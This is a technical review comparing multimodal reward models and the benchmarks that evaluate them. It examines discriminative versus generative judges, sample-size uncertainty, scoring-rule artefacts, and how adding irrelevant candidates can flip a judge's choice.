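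Breaking down the results can expose other biases too. In the reasoning task of Multimodal RewardBench 2, some responses contain images and others only text. Judges were 28 to 49 points more accurate when people preferred the response with an image than when they preferred the one without. Evidently the judges tended to favour images whether or not they helped.

### Benchmarks with four or more responses

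A benchmark can test whether a reward model picks the best response by giving it more than two to choose from, as RewardBench 2 does for text. Except for prompts with several correct answers, each of its 1,865 prompts comes with one correct response and three incorrect ones, and a model passes if it ranks the correct one first. Malik and colleagues chose four responses partly because random guessing then scores 25% instead of 50%, which leaves more room to tell weak models apart.

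They also avoided relying on taste. For 160 prompts with a precise requirement, such as not using the letter "u", a program checks the responses. For 475 prompts about facts, two language models have to agree on whether a response is accurate. People checked every mathematics item. About 70% of the prompts are unpublished questions from real users, so a reward model is unlikely to have seen them in training.

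RewardBench 2 doesn't test the choice between two good responses, except in its 102 prompts on ties. It also doesn't rank the three incorrect responses, so a reward model could score a near miss below complete nonsense without losing any points.

Yang and colleagues built two benchmarks with full rankings. MR2Bench-Image contains 240 prompts with user-uploaded images, divided equally among visual question answering, visual reasoning and safety. Each prompt has eight ranked answers.

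MR2Bench-Video started with 497 questions and answers from 19 models. 1,116 crowdworkers made about 94,000 comparisons. For each comparison, a worker watched a video, read the question and two answers side by side, and chose the better answer or declared a tie.

To turn these comparisons into rankings, Yang and colleagues built a preference graph for each question and removed arrows until no cycles remained, which cut the total from 57,998 arrows to 45,036. They then used a topological sort to list the answers so that each one comes after every answer that beats it. After dropping two questions, they drew four answers at random for each of the remaining 495.

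### Small samples and forced rankings

The new benchmarks have weaknesses of their own, starting with their size. The standard error of an accuracy p measured on n items is

√(p(1 − p)/n)

The joint scorer's 62.5% on the 240 items of MR2Bench-Image has a standard error of about 3.1 points, and its 50.7% on the 495 items of MR2Bench-Video has one of about 2.2 points. A 95% margin of error is roughly twice as large. Multimodal RewardBench, with over 5,000 pairs, has a standard error of about 0.6 points. Within one of the 80-prompt categories of MR2Bench-Image, the standard error is more than 5 points, so a 10-point difference between two models could be due to chance.

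These figures apply to one model at a time. Two models tend to get the same questions wrong, so comparing them question by question would be more precise. That comparison requires each model's individual answers, which published tables leave out.

Yang and colleagues could also use more of their data. Eight ranked answers contain 70 different sets of four, and the benchmark uses only one. Averaging over all 70 would remove the randomness from drawing a single set, but not the uncertainty from having only 240 prompts.

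A generative judge's best-of-4 score also depends on how it picks the best answer. On MR2Bench-Image, Qwen3-VL-32B scored 60.8% when it compared the answers in pairs and 67.5% when it chose among all four directly, while InternVL3-78B fell from 65.0% to 52.1%. Malik and colleagues tried two prompting methods on each generative model and reported the better result. This is fair to the generative models, but it gives them two attempts where discriminative models get one.

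GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-VL-32B generated answers for MR2Bench-Image and were also tested on it as judges, so they judged some of their own answers. A judge biased towards its own style would score higher if annotators usually ranked its answers first. Yang and colleagues don't report how often annotators ranked these models' answers first, or how well the annotators agreed with one another.

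The larger concern with MR2Bench-Video is that its rankings may not be reliable enough to treat as the truth. Each question has 19 answers, which form 171 pairs, so the 497 questions make about 85,000 pairs. The benchmark has 94,000 judgements, or slightly more than one per pair on average. A second worker might have judged a pair differently, and it is usually impossible to tell from the data whether a cycle reflects a real difference of opinion or one person's mistake.

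The 57,998 arrows cover only about 68% of the possible pairs. Most of the others were presumably ties. After the cycles were removed, about 53% of pairs still had a direct preference. The topological sort orders the rest, sometimes from indirect evidence (A beat B and B beat C, so A goes above C) and sometimes arbitrarily. If two answers each beat all the others but tied with each other, either could come first, and the benchmark would mark a reward model wrong for choosing the one that happened to come second.

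Yang and colleagues take the 50.7% best-of-4 accuracy of their best model as a sign that judging answers about video is still difficult. Noise in the rankings may partly explain the low accuracy. The human preferences that were kept all agree with the final order, and most of the removed ones probably don't, so a single human preference matches the order about 78% of the time or somewhat more. The best reward models also have a pairwise accuracy of about 78%. The comparison is rough, because the human preferences helped to determine the order and the reward models also had to rank pairs that people had called ties. Still, a crowdworker who took the test might not do much better than the models.

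A forced ranking also doesn't show how divided people were. If 51 of 100 people prefer A to B, the ranking puts A first, as it would if all 100 preferred A. A benchmark that recorded the votes could give a reward model partial credit for choosing B, or test whether its predicted probability was close to 51%. That would require many judgements of each pair, but MR2Bench-Video has about one per pair.

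## Which family ranks responses more accurately

Three teams have each built a discriminative and a generative reward model on the same backbone, and they disagree about which is more accurate. Two of them used Qwen3-VL-8B and published in May 2026. One found the generative model 9.5 points ahead, and the other found the discriminative model 4.5 points ahead. Differences in training and scoring probably explain much of the disagreement.

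### DeScore: write first, then score

In *Think, then Score*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave captions of real videos to several video generators and had annotators compare the generated videos in pairs. The annotators judged how well each video matched its caption in objects, motion, setting, style and camera movement. This produced 22,000 pairs for training and 1,469 for testing.

The three models in this comparison were all trained from Qwen3-VL-8B. The discriminative model takes one video and scores it with a value head. The generative model takes two videos, writes its reasoning, and names the better one. DeScore takes one video, writes an analysis, and then scores the video with a value head. The table shows their pairwise accuracy in May 2026. The GenAI-Bench and VideoGen-Bench figures leave out pairs that annotators called ties.

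| Model | Team's own test (%) | GenAI-Bench (%) | VideoGen-Bench (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminative variant | 58.8 | 58.5 | 58.9 |
| Generative variant | 68.3 | 69.7 | 71.2 |
| DeScore | 73.4 | 76.5 | 76.8 |

DeScore prompts the model to list the caption's requirements, describe the video's content, and rate the match from 0 to 2 on each of five dimensions. A special token follows this analysis, and the value head converts that token's hidden state into the score. MM-RLHF-Reward also writes a critique before scoring, but DeScore adds reinforcement learning to improve the written analysis.

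Training has two stages. First, the backbone writes analyses of the training videos, and the developers keep only those that agree with the annotators' preference. The developers then train the model to score with the Bradley–Terry loss. Because all the remaining analyses agree with the annotators, the value head could learn to predict the preference from the analysis alone. To prevent this, the developers delete the analysis from a random share of the examples.

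The second stage uses GRPO to reward analyses that follow the format, give the correct ratings and are long enough. At the same time, the Bradley–Terry loss keeps training the value head on the analyses the model now writes. Without that loss in the second stage, accuracy on VideoGen-Bench fell from 76.8% to 64.8%. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to the scoring no longer keeping up with the analyses as they improved.

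### Do token losses waste information?

Wang and colleagues argue that a judge learns less from each example when it writes its rating as a word. Suppose the correct rating is 5 and two judges each give "5" a 40% probability. The first gives the remaining 60% to "4", and the second gives it to "1". Their average ratings are 4.4 and 2.6, but the next-word loss is 0.92 for both because it depends only on the probability of the correct word.

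Reinforcement learning has a similar weakness. If the judge writes "1" and receives a low reward, training makes "1" less likely but doesn't indicate that the rating should have been higher. The Bradley–Terry loss always pushes the preferred response's score up and the other's down.

This criticism is reasonable for judges that write ratings, but it can't explain DeScore's lead over the generative variant, which names the better of two videos. With only two possible verdicts, no wrong answer is closer to correct than another, and the next-word loss on the verdict has the same form as the Bradley–Terry loss. Developers of rating judges can also make the reward depend on the size of the error, as RewardAnything's training does.

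A better explanation for DeScore's lead may be that GRPO gives the whole output a single reward, so training can't separate bad reasoning from a bad final verdict. For example, R1-Reward's reasoning initially tended to favor one response while its verdict chose the other. DeScore's value head has its own loss, so training corrects it directly, whatever the quality of the analysis.

Wang and colleagues also offer a proof that the noise in GRPO's updates grows with output length, but the proof leaves out the division by output length in their GRPO formula. With that division, the noise would shrink as outputs got longer, although the useful signal would too. Their training curves show accuracy fluctuating more under GRPO than under the Bradley–Terry loss, but the proof doesn't establish why.

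### How well matched the three models were

The generative variant had several advantages over the discriminative one. It learned from reasoning generated by Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much stronger model, and its reinforcement learning stage used extra data. It also received both videos at once.

The discriminative variant may also have had too little training. Wang and colleagues trained it with LoRA at a learning rate of 0.000002, while Yang and colleagues trained their joint scorer with LoRA matrices of the same rank at a learning rate 50 times as high. DeScore's second stage, by contrast, fine-tuned the entire model. Undertraining would fit the results, since on all three tests the discriminative variant got about 59%, while VideoAlign, an earlier model with a similar design, got between 64% and 73%.

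The first training stage allows a fairer comparison, because the versions with and without written analyses used the same pairs and settings. Adding the analyses, with random deletion, raised accuracy by 6.8 points on the team's own test, 10.0 on GenAI-Bench and 8.3 on VideoGen-Bench. This is decent evidence that writing an analysis first helps a value head. The gain for a value head with as much training as DeScore is unknown, because the paper has no version without analyses that went through the second stage.

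### Published video models

Wang and colleagues also tested six published models in May 2026. VideoAlign beat all four generative models on all three tests.

| Model | Family | Team's own test (%) | GenAI-Bench (%) | VideoGen-Bench (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VideoAlign | Discriminative | 64.2 | 72.8 | 72.2 |
| VideoScore | Discriminative | 55.2 | 72.0 | 50.3 |
| VisionReward | Generative | 57.1 | 72.4 | 61.1 |
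| UnifiedReward | Generative | 49.2 | 68.6 | 56.4 |
| UnifiedReward-Thinking | Generative | 57.8 | 70.9 | 58.2 |
| VideoScore2 | Generative | 61.7 | 61.6 | 49.7 |

VideoScore is also discriminative, but on VideoGen-Bench it was no more accurate than chance. It trailed VideoAlign by 22 points, a larger gap than the one between VideoAlign and each of three of the four generative models. One difference between the two is that VideoAlign learned from preferences through the Bradley–Terry loss, while VideoScore learned to reproduce numerical ratings.

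VideoAlign also had an advantage on VideoGen-Bench because the paper that introduced VideoAlign is one of the benchmark's two sources. The labels in this test recorded which video matched its prompt better. VideoAlign scores this separately, but Wang and colleagues had to use overall scores for VisionReward and UnifiedReward-Thinking.

The choice of labels may matter a great deal. The MSRL paper (Wang et al., March 2026) lists the reasoning version of UnifiedReward at 80.5% on what appears to be the same set of pairs. That is 22 points higher than in the DeScore paper and well above VideoAlign's 72.2%. The higher figure may come from labels for overall quality.

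Counting ties changes the order as well. When models could call a pair a tie, UnifiedReward-Thinking led on GenAI-Bench with 54.8%, ahead of DeScore's 50.4% and VideoAlign's 49.4%.

The DeScore paper argues that discriminative models need far more training data, because a preference label shows which video won but not why. It reports that DeScore beat the leading models with 76% less data. However, the other team that used Qwen3-VL-8B found nearly the opposite.

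### The opposite result on video questions

Wei and colleagues trained VideoDRM, a discriminative model, and VideoGRM, a generative one, to judge answers to questions about videos. Both started from Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct with a frozen image encoder and trained on the same 245,000 pairs, 35,000 of them about videos. VideoDRM scored 63.8% and VideoGRM 59.3% on the team's own benchmark, VURB (Video Understanding Reward Bench).

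When trained on only the 35,000 video pairs, the discriminative model scored 62.5% and the generative model scored 54.0%. Adding 210,000 image pairs raised the discriminative model's accuracy by 1.3 points and the generative model's by 5.3. In this experiment, the generative model needed more data than the discriminative one.

But the training wasn't equal here either. VideoDRM was trained on three passes through the data and VideoGRM on one. VideoGRM was also trained only with reinforcement learning, without the worked examples that R1-Reward and DeScore's generative variant received first. Its reward was 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one.

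The gap also depends on the task. This table gives both models' accuracy in May 2026 on VURB and on VideoRewardBench.

| Benchmark | Task | VideoDRM (%) | VideoGRM (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VURB | General video questions | 65.6 | 54.7 |
| VURB | Reasoning | 62.8 | 62.0 |
| VURB | Long videos | 62.2 | 61.8 |
| VideoRewardBench | Perception, long answers | 73.9 | 76.2 |
| VideoRewardBench | Perception, short answers | 56.2 | 54.1 |
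| VideoRewardBench | Knowledge | 54.2 | 58.2 |
| VideoRewardBench | Reasoning | 56.8 | 60.3 |
| VideoRewardBench | Safety | 80.3 | 73.5 |

Nearly all of VideoDRM's lead on VURB comes from general video questions. On VideoRewardBench, the two models have almost the same overall score, at 64.7% and 64.6%. The generative model does better on knowledge and reasoning, while the discriminative model does better on safety.

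VURB's scoring rule also disadvantages generative judges. Each judge gives eight verdicts on a pair, with the responses in random order, and Wei and colleagues count the pair as correct only if the judge picks the better response more than four times, so a four–four split counts as an error. A judge that flipped a coin for each verdict would split evenly on 27% of pairs and score 36%, while a discriminative model with random scores would get 50%.

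If VideoGRM split evenly on 9% of pairs, half credit for those pairs would close the whole 4.5-point gap, but Wei and colleagues don't report how often it did. The rule also makes Flex-Judge, a generative judge trained only on text, look much worse than chance. Its score of 37.3% is well below the usual 50%, but coin flips would score about the same under this rule.

### Results by task

MSRL provides the best-matched comparison across many tasks. As baselines for its own method, it trained an ordinary discriminative model and an ordinary generative one on the same multimodal pairs, using InternVL3.5 backbones with four and eight billion parameters. The table shows the generative model's accuracy minus the discriminative model's, in points, as of March 2026.

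| Task | Benchmark | 4 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| General image questions | VL-RewardBench | +2.2 | +2.4 |
| Hallucination | VL-RewardBench | −1.4 | −1.1 |
| Reasoning | VL-RewardBench | −3.0 | +5.8 |
| Knowledge | Multimodal RewardBench | +1.5 | −0.8 |
| Safety | Multimodal RewardBench | −3.1 | −4.3 |
| Visual question answering | Multimodal RewardBench | −3.0 | +3.1 |
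| Image generation | GenAI-Bench | −6.7 | −2.1 |
| Video understanding | ShareGPTVideo | −1.8 | +6.1 |
| Video generation | GenAI-Bench | −0.5 | −2.0 |
| Video generation | VideoGen-RewardBench | −1.6 | +1.8 |

On average, the discriminative model scores slightly higher with the smaller backbone, and the generative model scores slightly higher with the larger one. The average gap is less than 3 points on VL-RewardBench, on Multimodal RewardBench, and across the four image-generation and video tests.

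A larger backbone may make written reasoning more useful, which would explain why the generative model gains on reasoning and video understanding. But some of these differences are probably noise. On GenAI-Bench's video pairs, moving from four to eight billion parameters lowered the discriminative model's accuracy by 6.1 points and the generative model's by 7.6. A larger backbone seems unlikely to be that much worse at judging videos, so a 2-point gap between families on the same test is weak evidence that one is better. The reasoning part of VL-RewardBench has only 318 pairs, so each score has a margin of error of about 5 points either way.

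The most consistent result is on safety, where the discriminative model leads at both sizes. VideoDRM also leads on safety on VideoRewardBench. But safety scores differ far more within each family than between the two. In September 2025, *VideoRewardBench* reported safety scores of 80.1% for Skywork-VL-Reward and 38.7% for IXC-2.5-Reward, both discriminative models. Among general models used as judges, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 80.1% and the much larger Qwen2.5-VL-72B scored 44.7%.

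Discriminative models also lead slightly on hallucination and by 2.1 to 6.7 points on image generation. The image-generation result may not hold for other training data. In October 2025, Jin and colleagues tested two of their own models on pairs of generated images, and the generative model scored 71.2%, compared with 67.1% for the discriminative one.

With the larger backbone, MSRL beat the discriminative baseline by 11.6 points on VL-RewardBench, but only MSRL had the extra text-only training, so this isn't a fair comparison of the two families. BaseReward's experiments suggest that some text data would have helped the baseline too.

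### What training data can do

Jin and colleagues' two models show how much the choice of data can matter. Omni-RewardModel-BT is discriminative, while Omni-RewardModel-R1 is generative and writes its reasoning and a verdict. Their benchmark, Omni-RewardBench, gives the user's criterion with each pair of responses. On the seven tasks both models can handle, the discriminative model averaged 74.5% accuracy and the generative one 69.7%, excluding ties.

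However, the discriminative model was trained on 317,000 pairs and the generative one on 10,000, and they had different backbones. Used as a judge without any reward training, the discriminative model's backbone averaged 62.1% on those seven tasks, and the generative model's backbone averaged 67.4%. Reward training therefore added about 12 points for the discriminative model and 2 for the generative one, but the discriminative model had more than 30 times as much training data.

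Their other experiments vary the data and keep the family and backbone fixed. The table shows the accuracy of the discriminative model in October 2025 when it trained on only some of the pairs.

| Training pairs | Answers about images (%) | Generated images (%) | Generated videos (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers about images only | 73.7 | 47.6 | 54.9 |
| Generated images and videos only | 55.4 | 67.8 | 73.6 |
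| Full mixture | 72.8 | 67.1 | 72.8 |

Changing the training pairs moved accuracy on a task by as much as 20 points. In matched comparisons, the two families differed by less than 10 points overall, so a published model's lead could easily come from training on more examples relevant to the task.

The same caution applies to Jin and colleagues' results on VL-RewardBench. The discriminative model scored 94.2% on hallucination but only 60.4% on reasoning. Its training set included 83,000 pairs from RLAIF-V, which overlaps with the benchmark, and this overlap may account for part of the hallucination score. The generative model was trained on 10,000 pairs from the same data mixture and scored similarly, with 90.2% on hallucination and 59.0% on reasoning.

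### The six-benchmark table

In April 2026, Yang and colleagues compared their four-billion-parameter joint scorer with 16 other models, including general vision-language models used as judges, and the scorer had the highest average.

| Model | VL-RewardBench | Multimodal RewardBench | MM-RLHF RewardBench | MR2Bench-Image | VideoRewardBench | MR2Bench-Video | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
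| Joint scorer | 82.2 | 73.2 | 92.4 | 62.5 | 66.3 | 50.7 | 71.2 |
| GPT-5 | 75.0 | 64.6 | 71.8 | 87.1 | 68.2 | 50.1 | 69.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70.5 | 82.4 | 70.6 | 71.2 | 63.2 | 49.7 | 67.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 68.6 | 78.2 | 70.0 | 72.9 | 67.5 | 49.1 | 67.7 |
| R1-Reward | 71.4 | 82.2 | 80.6 | 58.8 | 61.2 | 44.9 | 66.5 |
| Skywork-VL-Reward | 69.0 | 74.2 | 72.4 | 52.9 | 62.9 | 46.7 | 63.0 |

According to the paper's abstract, the joint scorer achieves state-of-the-art results on all six benchmarks, but in this table it leads on only three. Gemini 2.5 Pro and R1-Reward are about 9 points ahead of it on Multimodal RewardBench. GPT-5 is almost 25 points ahead on MR2Bench-Image, although it also generated some of the answers in that test. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 are ahead on VideoRewardBench. On MR2Bench-Video, the joint scorer leads GPT-5 by three questions out of 495.

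The joint scorer's average depends heavily on MM-RLHF RewardBench, which has just 170 pairs but counts as much as Multimodal RewardBench, which has 5,211. Without MM-RLHF RewardBench, GPT-5 would average 69.0% and the joint scorer 67.0%. Among the larger benchmarks, the joint scorer does best on VL-RewardBench, but some of its training data came from the same sources as that test.

GPT-5's score on Multimodal RewardBench also looks suspiciously low, because Jin and colleagues list the older GPT-4o 7 points higher, at 71.5%. A prompt that doesn't suit GPT-5 seems a more likely explanation than a decline in ability.

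R1-Reward and Skywork-VL-Reward are more closely matched, because both start from Qwen2.5-VL-7B. R1-Reward, the generative model, scores 2.4 to 8.2 points higher on the four image benchmarks, while Skywork-VL-Reward scores less than 2 points higher on the two video benchmarks. But the models were trained on different preference pairs, and three of R1-Reward's image scores come from its developers' paper rather than from tests by Yang and colleagues.

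The table also doesn't show whether a value head ranks responses more accurately than the backbone does when prompted to judge them. Yang and colleagues used 73,000 examples to train value heads on two backbones, with each head scoring one response at a time. They also used the same backbones as judges without any reward training.

| Backbone | Use | Average on six benchmarks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Molmo2-4B | Judge, no reward training | 59.7 |
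| Molmo2-4B | Value head, one response at a time | 54.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | Judge, no reward training | 63.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | Value head, one response at a time | 63.0 |

The untrained judge ranked responses more accurately than the value head with Molmo2-4B, and the two were about level overall with Qwen3-VL-4B. With Qwen, the value head was 6 to 9 points better on the three pairwise image benchmarks, while the judge was 7 to 11 points better on VideoRewardBench and the two best-of-4 benchmarks. Training had evidently taught the value head preferences like those in the image benchmarks but somewhat reduced its accuracy on the others.

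### The same model with very different scores

Benchmark results also depend on how researchers run each model. *VideoRewardBench* and Yang and colleagues tested several of the same models on the same 1,563 pairs. These are the models' accuracies, averaged over the five task categories.

| Model | Family | *VideoRewardBench*, September 2025 (%) | Yang and colleagues, April 2026 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
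| Skywork-VL-Reward | Discriminative | 60.4 | 62.9 |
| IXC-2.5-Reward | Discriminative | 54.4 | 57.1 |
| MM-RLHF-Reward | Critique, then score | 51.6 | 52.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Generative, general | 64.4 | 63.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Generative, general | 54.9 | 55.3 |
| R1-Reward | Generative, specialised | 38.4 | 61.2 |
| LLaVA-Critic (7 billion parameters) | Generative, specialised | 56.9 | 14.7 |

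Most of the scores agree to within 3 points, but R1-Reward's differ by 23 points and LLaVA-Critic's by 42. Poor judgement can't explain an accuracy of 14.7% when there are only two choices. On the safety pairs, LLaVA-Critic scored 77.5% in September 2025 and 1.4% in April 2026. The most likely cause is that the model often declared ties or failed to give a verdict in the expected form, and the test counted these as errors. A value head always returns a number, so it can't fail this way.

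The discrepancy affects conclusions about whole families. *VideoRewardBench* found that R1-Reward, which was trained on images and text but not video, was 15.6 points less accurate overall than its backbone. It concluded that reinforcement learning doesn't necessarily help judges generalise from images to video. But in Yang and colleagues' test, R1-Reward was 5.9 points more accurate than its backbone. Anyone using a specialised judge should check how many of its outputs contain a readable verdict before drawing conclusions about its accuracy.

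A generative model's accuracy also depends on how many verdicts are sampled. In *VideoRewardBench*, taking the majority of nine verdicts instead of a single one raised R1-Reward's accuracy by 14.3 points and its backbone's by 5.5. A discriminative model gains nothing from repetition because it gives the same score every time. A fair comparison would give both families the same amount of computation, but most published tests sample one verdict from a generative judge, and VURB samples eight.

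Video models also receive different numbers of frames. LLaVA-Critic's 72-billion-parameter version improved from 52% to 63% on VideoRewardBench as the input grew from one frame to 64. In VURB, where some videos last an hour, GPT-5.2 received at most 16 frames per video because of interface limits, while many open models received up to 240.

### Pairs against single responses

Most of these tests give generative judges both responses together but give discriminative models one response at a time. In those tests, the gap in accuracy combines the effect of the model family with the effect of receiving both responses together, and the second effect can be larger.

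Jin and colleagues tested six general models as both pairwise and pointwise judges in October 2025. All six were much less accurate when they rated responses one at a time.

| Judge | Pairwise (%) | Pointwise (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 71.6 | 53.3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 69.6 | 50.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 69.4 | 49.5 |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.2 | 51.0 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 66.6 | 37.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 61.6 | 43.6 |

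Much of the drop may come from tied ratings, but these judges still needed to see both responses to be competitive. The value heads in the earlier comparisons reached similar accuracy while seeing only one response, so their results are more impressive than they look in the tables.

Training can remove the disadvantage of rating answers one at a time. UnifiedReward was trained on both single ratings and pairwise comparisons. When Wei and colleagues tested a recent version on VURB in May 2026, it scored 54.5% when rating answers individually and 54.0% when comparing them, although the rule on split votes penalized the pairwise format.

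Written reasoning doesn't always help either. Jin and colleagues tested judge models with and without it, and found that reasoning made weaker models more accurate but had little effect on stronger ones, sometimes lowering their accuracy slightly. This fits the idea that strong models can already make the comparison in a single pass. DeScore's gain from writing an analysis, measured on an eight-billion-parameter backbone, might therefore be smaller on a stronger one.

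### Newer general-purpose judges

Some tests from 2026 include models newer than GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. These newer models were not trained specifically as reward models, but they often match or beat models that were.

| Judge | Benchmark and date | Judge's accuracy (%) | Best specialised model in the same test (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | Multimodal RewardBench, March 2026 | 91.1 | 81.3 (MSRL with 16 votes) |
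| Gemini 3 Pro | VL-RewardBench, March 2026 | 73.4 | 77.5 (MSRL with 16 votes) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | MR2Bench-Video, best of 4, April 2026 | 52.3 | 50.7 (joint scorer) |
| GPT-5.2 | VURB, May 2026 | 62.9 | 63.8 (VideoDRM) |

The gaps on the two video benchmarks are too small to mean much, and GPT-5.2 was limited to 16 frames and subject to the rule on split votes. Gemini 3 Pro's lead of almost 10 points on Multimodal RewardBench is far outside the margin of error, but it may partly reflect skill at answering questions, since more than half of the benchmark's labels come from known answers. Gemini 3 Pro was much weaker on the general questions in VL-RewardBench, where it scored 54.6%, compared with 75.4% for MSRL without voting.

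Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have all released stronger models since these tests, so the scores probably understate what a general-purpose judge could do by December 2026. The best of these models are available only as services that return text. Outside developers can't attach a value head to them, so those who want their accuracy have to use them as generative judges.

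## Should a score depend on the rival responses?

Unlike independent scorers, joint scorers and listwise judges can rate an answer differently when its rivals change. Some tasks require ratings that depend on the rivals, while in others this dependence causes errors, so it matters which kind of task human preference resembles.

### When the right choice depends on the set

Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Decision Models Compare Candidates?*, describe a task that independent scoring can't solve, which is to pick the median of three numbers. The median of {2, 5, 8} is 5, and the median of {2, 5, 1} is 2. An independent scorer gives 2 and 5 the same scores in both sets. It needs to score 5 above 2 to get the first set right and 2 above 5 to get the second right, so it always gets at least one wrong. More training data or a bigger model wouldn't help. A model whose scores can depend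 on the whole set can get both right.

To find out how much this matters in practice, they tested decisions that AI agents make, such as which software tool to use or which part of a web page to click. They trained several versions of a text-only language model with two billion parameters. Pointwise versions score each candidate alone, while setwise versions put all the candidates in one prompt. A version called Candidate Attention processes each candidate separately, then passes the results through a small attention layer so that each score can depend on the other candidates.

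The table shows accuracy on some of the tasks in November 2026, using the best pointwise and the best setwise version for each.

| Task | Pointwise (%) | Setwise (%) | Candidate Attention (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a tool for a situation | 82.3 | 85.0 | 80.5 |
| Choosing among similar tools | 74.8 | 76.7 | 74.3 |
| Choosing a function | 91.1 | 93.4 | 91.0 |
| Yes-or-no questions about functions | 60.9 | 75.9 | 59.5 |
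| Choosing among up to 16 web elements | 23.2 | 26.3 | 21.2 |
| Choosing among up to 64 web elements | 16.4 | 15.3 | 15.2 |
| Choosing an action (Open-Jev) | 62.6 | 41.6 | 62.2 |

The two largest gaps have little to do with comparing candidates. The yes-or-no questions offer no rival functions to compare. The right answer was "yes" for only 16.5% of them, but one pointwise version output "yes" 52% of the time, compared with 26% for the setwise version. In Open-Jev, 105 of the 500 choices come from a video game that offers the same seven actions at every step, and one action is nearly always right. The pointwise versions chose it 89.5% of the time and the setwise versions never did, which accounts for about 19 points of the 21-point gap between them. Li and colleagues suggest that the setwise versions had learned a bias toward certain option letters.

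The only remaining setwise lead is two or three points on choosing tools and functions. Even this may come from the prompt format, because Candidate Attention also has access to all the candidates and did no better than the pointwise versions.

They also built puzzles like the median example. Some ask for the tool with the median fee, and others for the only tool whose function no other tool duplicates. The puzzles come in pairs, and replacing one tool reverses which of two unchanged tools is the right choice. An independent scorer can solve at most one puzzle in each pair, or 50% overall.

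When a tenth of the training examples were puzzles, a setwise version solved 99.7% of new puzzles of the same kind and 90.0% of puzzles whose fees, functions and wording differed from those in training. With no puzzles in training, it solved 25.8% and 22.5%. Candidate Attention solved 33.1% and 19.8% after the same puzzle training, about the same as a pointwise version. Access to the other candidates was therefore not enough to solve the puzzles, because the setwise model also needed training examples that required comparison, and Candidate Attention mostly failed to learn from such examples.

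### Is preference like a median?

The median depends on the set by definition, but the quality of an answer about the kayaker depends on the photograph and the question. A bad rival answer doesn't make a correct description less correct. In best-of-N selection, the user also receives only the winner, so a preference that depends on seeing the losing answers doesn't help the user.

Benchmark developers tend to assume that an answer's score does not depend on its rivals. Yang and colleagues drew the four answers for each MR2Bench-Image prompt from a ranking of eight, which is valid only if the other four did not affect the order. The rankings in MR2Bench-Video come from comparisons of two answers at a time. On either benchmark, a model cannot earn credit for correctly changing its preference between two answers when a third appears.

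Some preferences depend on which other pictures are chosen. Someone choosing six pictures for a web page probably wants variety, so a picture is less valuable if the set already includes a near-duplicate. But best-of-N selection returns a single picture, so near-duplicates among the candidates don't make it less valuable.

A better argument for letting rivals affect a score is that they can contain information. If one answer mentions the kayaker's black helmet, a judge that had overlooked it can check the photograph again and correct its assessment of the other answers. This improves the judge's estimate of how the answers rank without changing their true order. That is a reason to show a judge several answers, provided that they help more often than they mislead.

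### Sen's condition

The economist Amartya Sen described a condition for consistent choice that can be used to test whether a judge is being misled. Suppose a judge picks image A from A, B and C, and someone then adds image D. The judge may stay with A or switch to D, but it shouldn't switch to B. Independent scorers always satisfy this condition, because adding D leaves the other three scores unchanged. A rule that picks the median violates it, since adding 0 and 1 to {2, 5, 8} changes the median from 5 to 2. So a method that always satisfies Sen's condition can't always find the median.

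People violate the condition too. Chang and colleagues cite Huber, Payne and Puto (1982) on the decoy effect, in which adding an inferior option changes how people choose between the others. A reward model that reproduced this effect would predict more accurately what people pick from a given set, but it would be less useful for choosing a single image to give someone.

A strong new candidate might be a legitimate reason to compare A and B differently, so Chang and colleagues added only images that the judge ranked below both.

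### Fifty worse images and fifty copies

They started with 300 prompts from HPDv2, a dataset in which people have ranked nine generated images for each prompt. A, B and C were the three highest-ranked images for each prompt. The added images were low-ranked ones for the same prompt or the lowest-ranked ones for other prompts. They used an added image only if the judge rated it at least one point below both A and B when rating each image on its own, and preferred both A and B to it in both presentation orders.

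In one example, Qwen3-VL-32B confidently picked A from A, B and C. It switched to B when the options also included an image made for a different prompt, which it had rated 1.1 out of 10.

One such case could be noise, so they tried up to 50 worse images with each set, one at a time, and counted the sets in which the winner wasn't the same every time. As a control, they did the same with up to 50 near-identical copies of one worse image, which differed only in compression, position (by about a pixel), and brightness (by 1%). The table shows the share of sets in which the winner changed, as of November 2026.

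| Judge | Worse images (%) | Near-identical copies (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 40.1 | 9.0 | 31.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 39.5 | 17.1 | 22.4 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 33.6 | 10.1 | 23.5 |
| Mistral-Small-3.1-24B | 45.3 | 18.1 | 27.2 |
| UnifiedReward-7B | 46.4 | 17.6 | 28.9 |

The added image itself almost never won, so the judges were switching among A, B and C. Qwen3-VL-8B did the same with text answers. When it chose among three answers to VL-RewardBench questions, the share of sets where the winner changed was 36.2 percentage points higher with added bad answers than with the control.

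These figures measure how often at least one of about 50 images can change the winner. A single image changes it much less often. With Qwen3-VL-8B, the winner differed from the most common one in 7.2% of sets for one worse image drawn at random, and in 2.0% for one near-identical copy.

The quality of the added image also matters less than the title *One Worse Image Flips the Winner* suggests. Adding one worse image to A, B and C changed Qwen3-VL-8B's choice among those three in 26.8% of sets, and adding a plain grey square changed it in 22.4%. Fifty good images made for other prompts had about as much effect as the 50 bad ones. Almost anything extra in the message seems able to change a close decision. Using images that the judge considers worse makes it clear that the change is a mistake.

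Most of the affected decisions were close. Replacing B and C with the images that people ranked fifth and ninth reduced the difference for Qwen3-VL-32B from 22.4 points to 8.8. But close decisions are common in practice, because best-of-N selection and GRPO compare outputs from a single policy. In groups of eight images from one generator, replacing one losing image with another changed Qwen3-VL-8B's choice among the other seven in 43.7% of groups, compared with 26.1% for the control.

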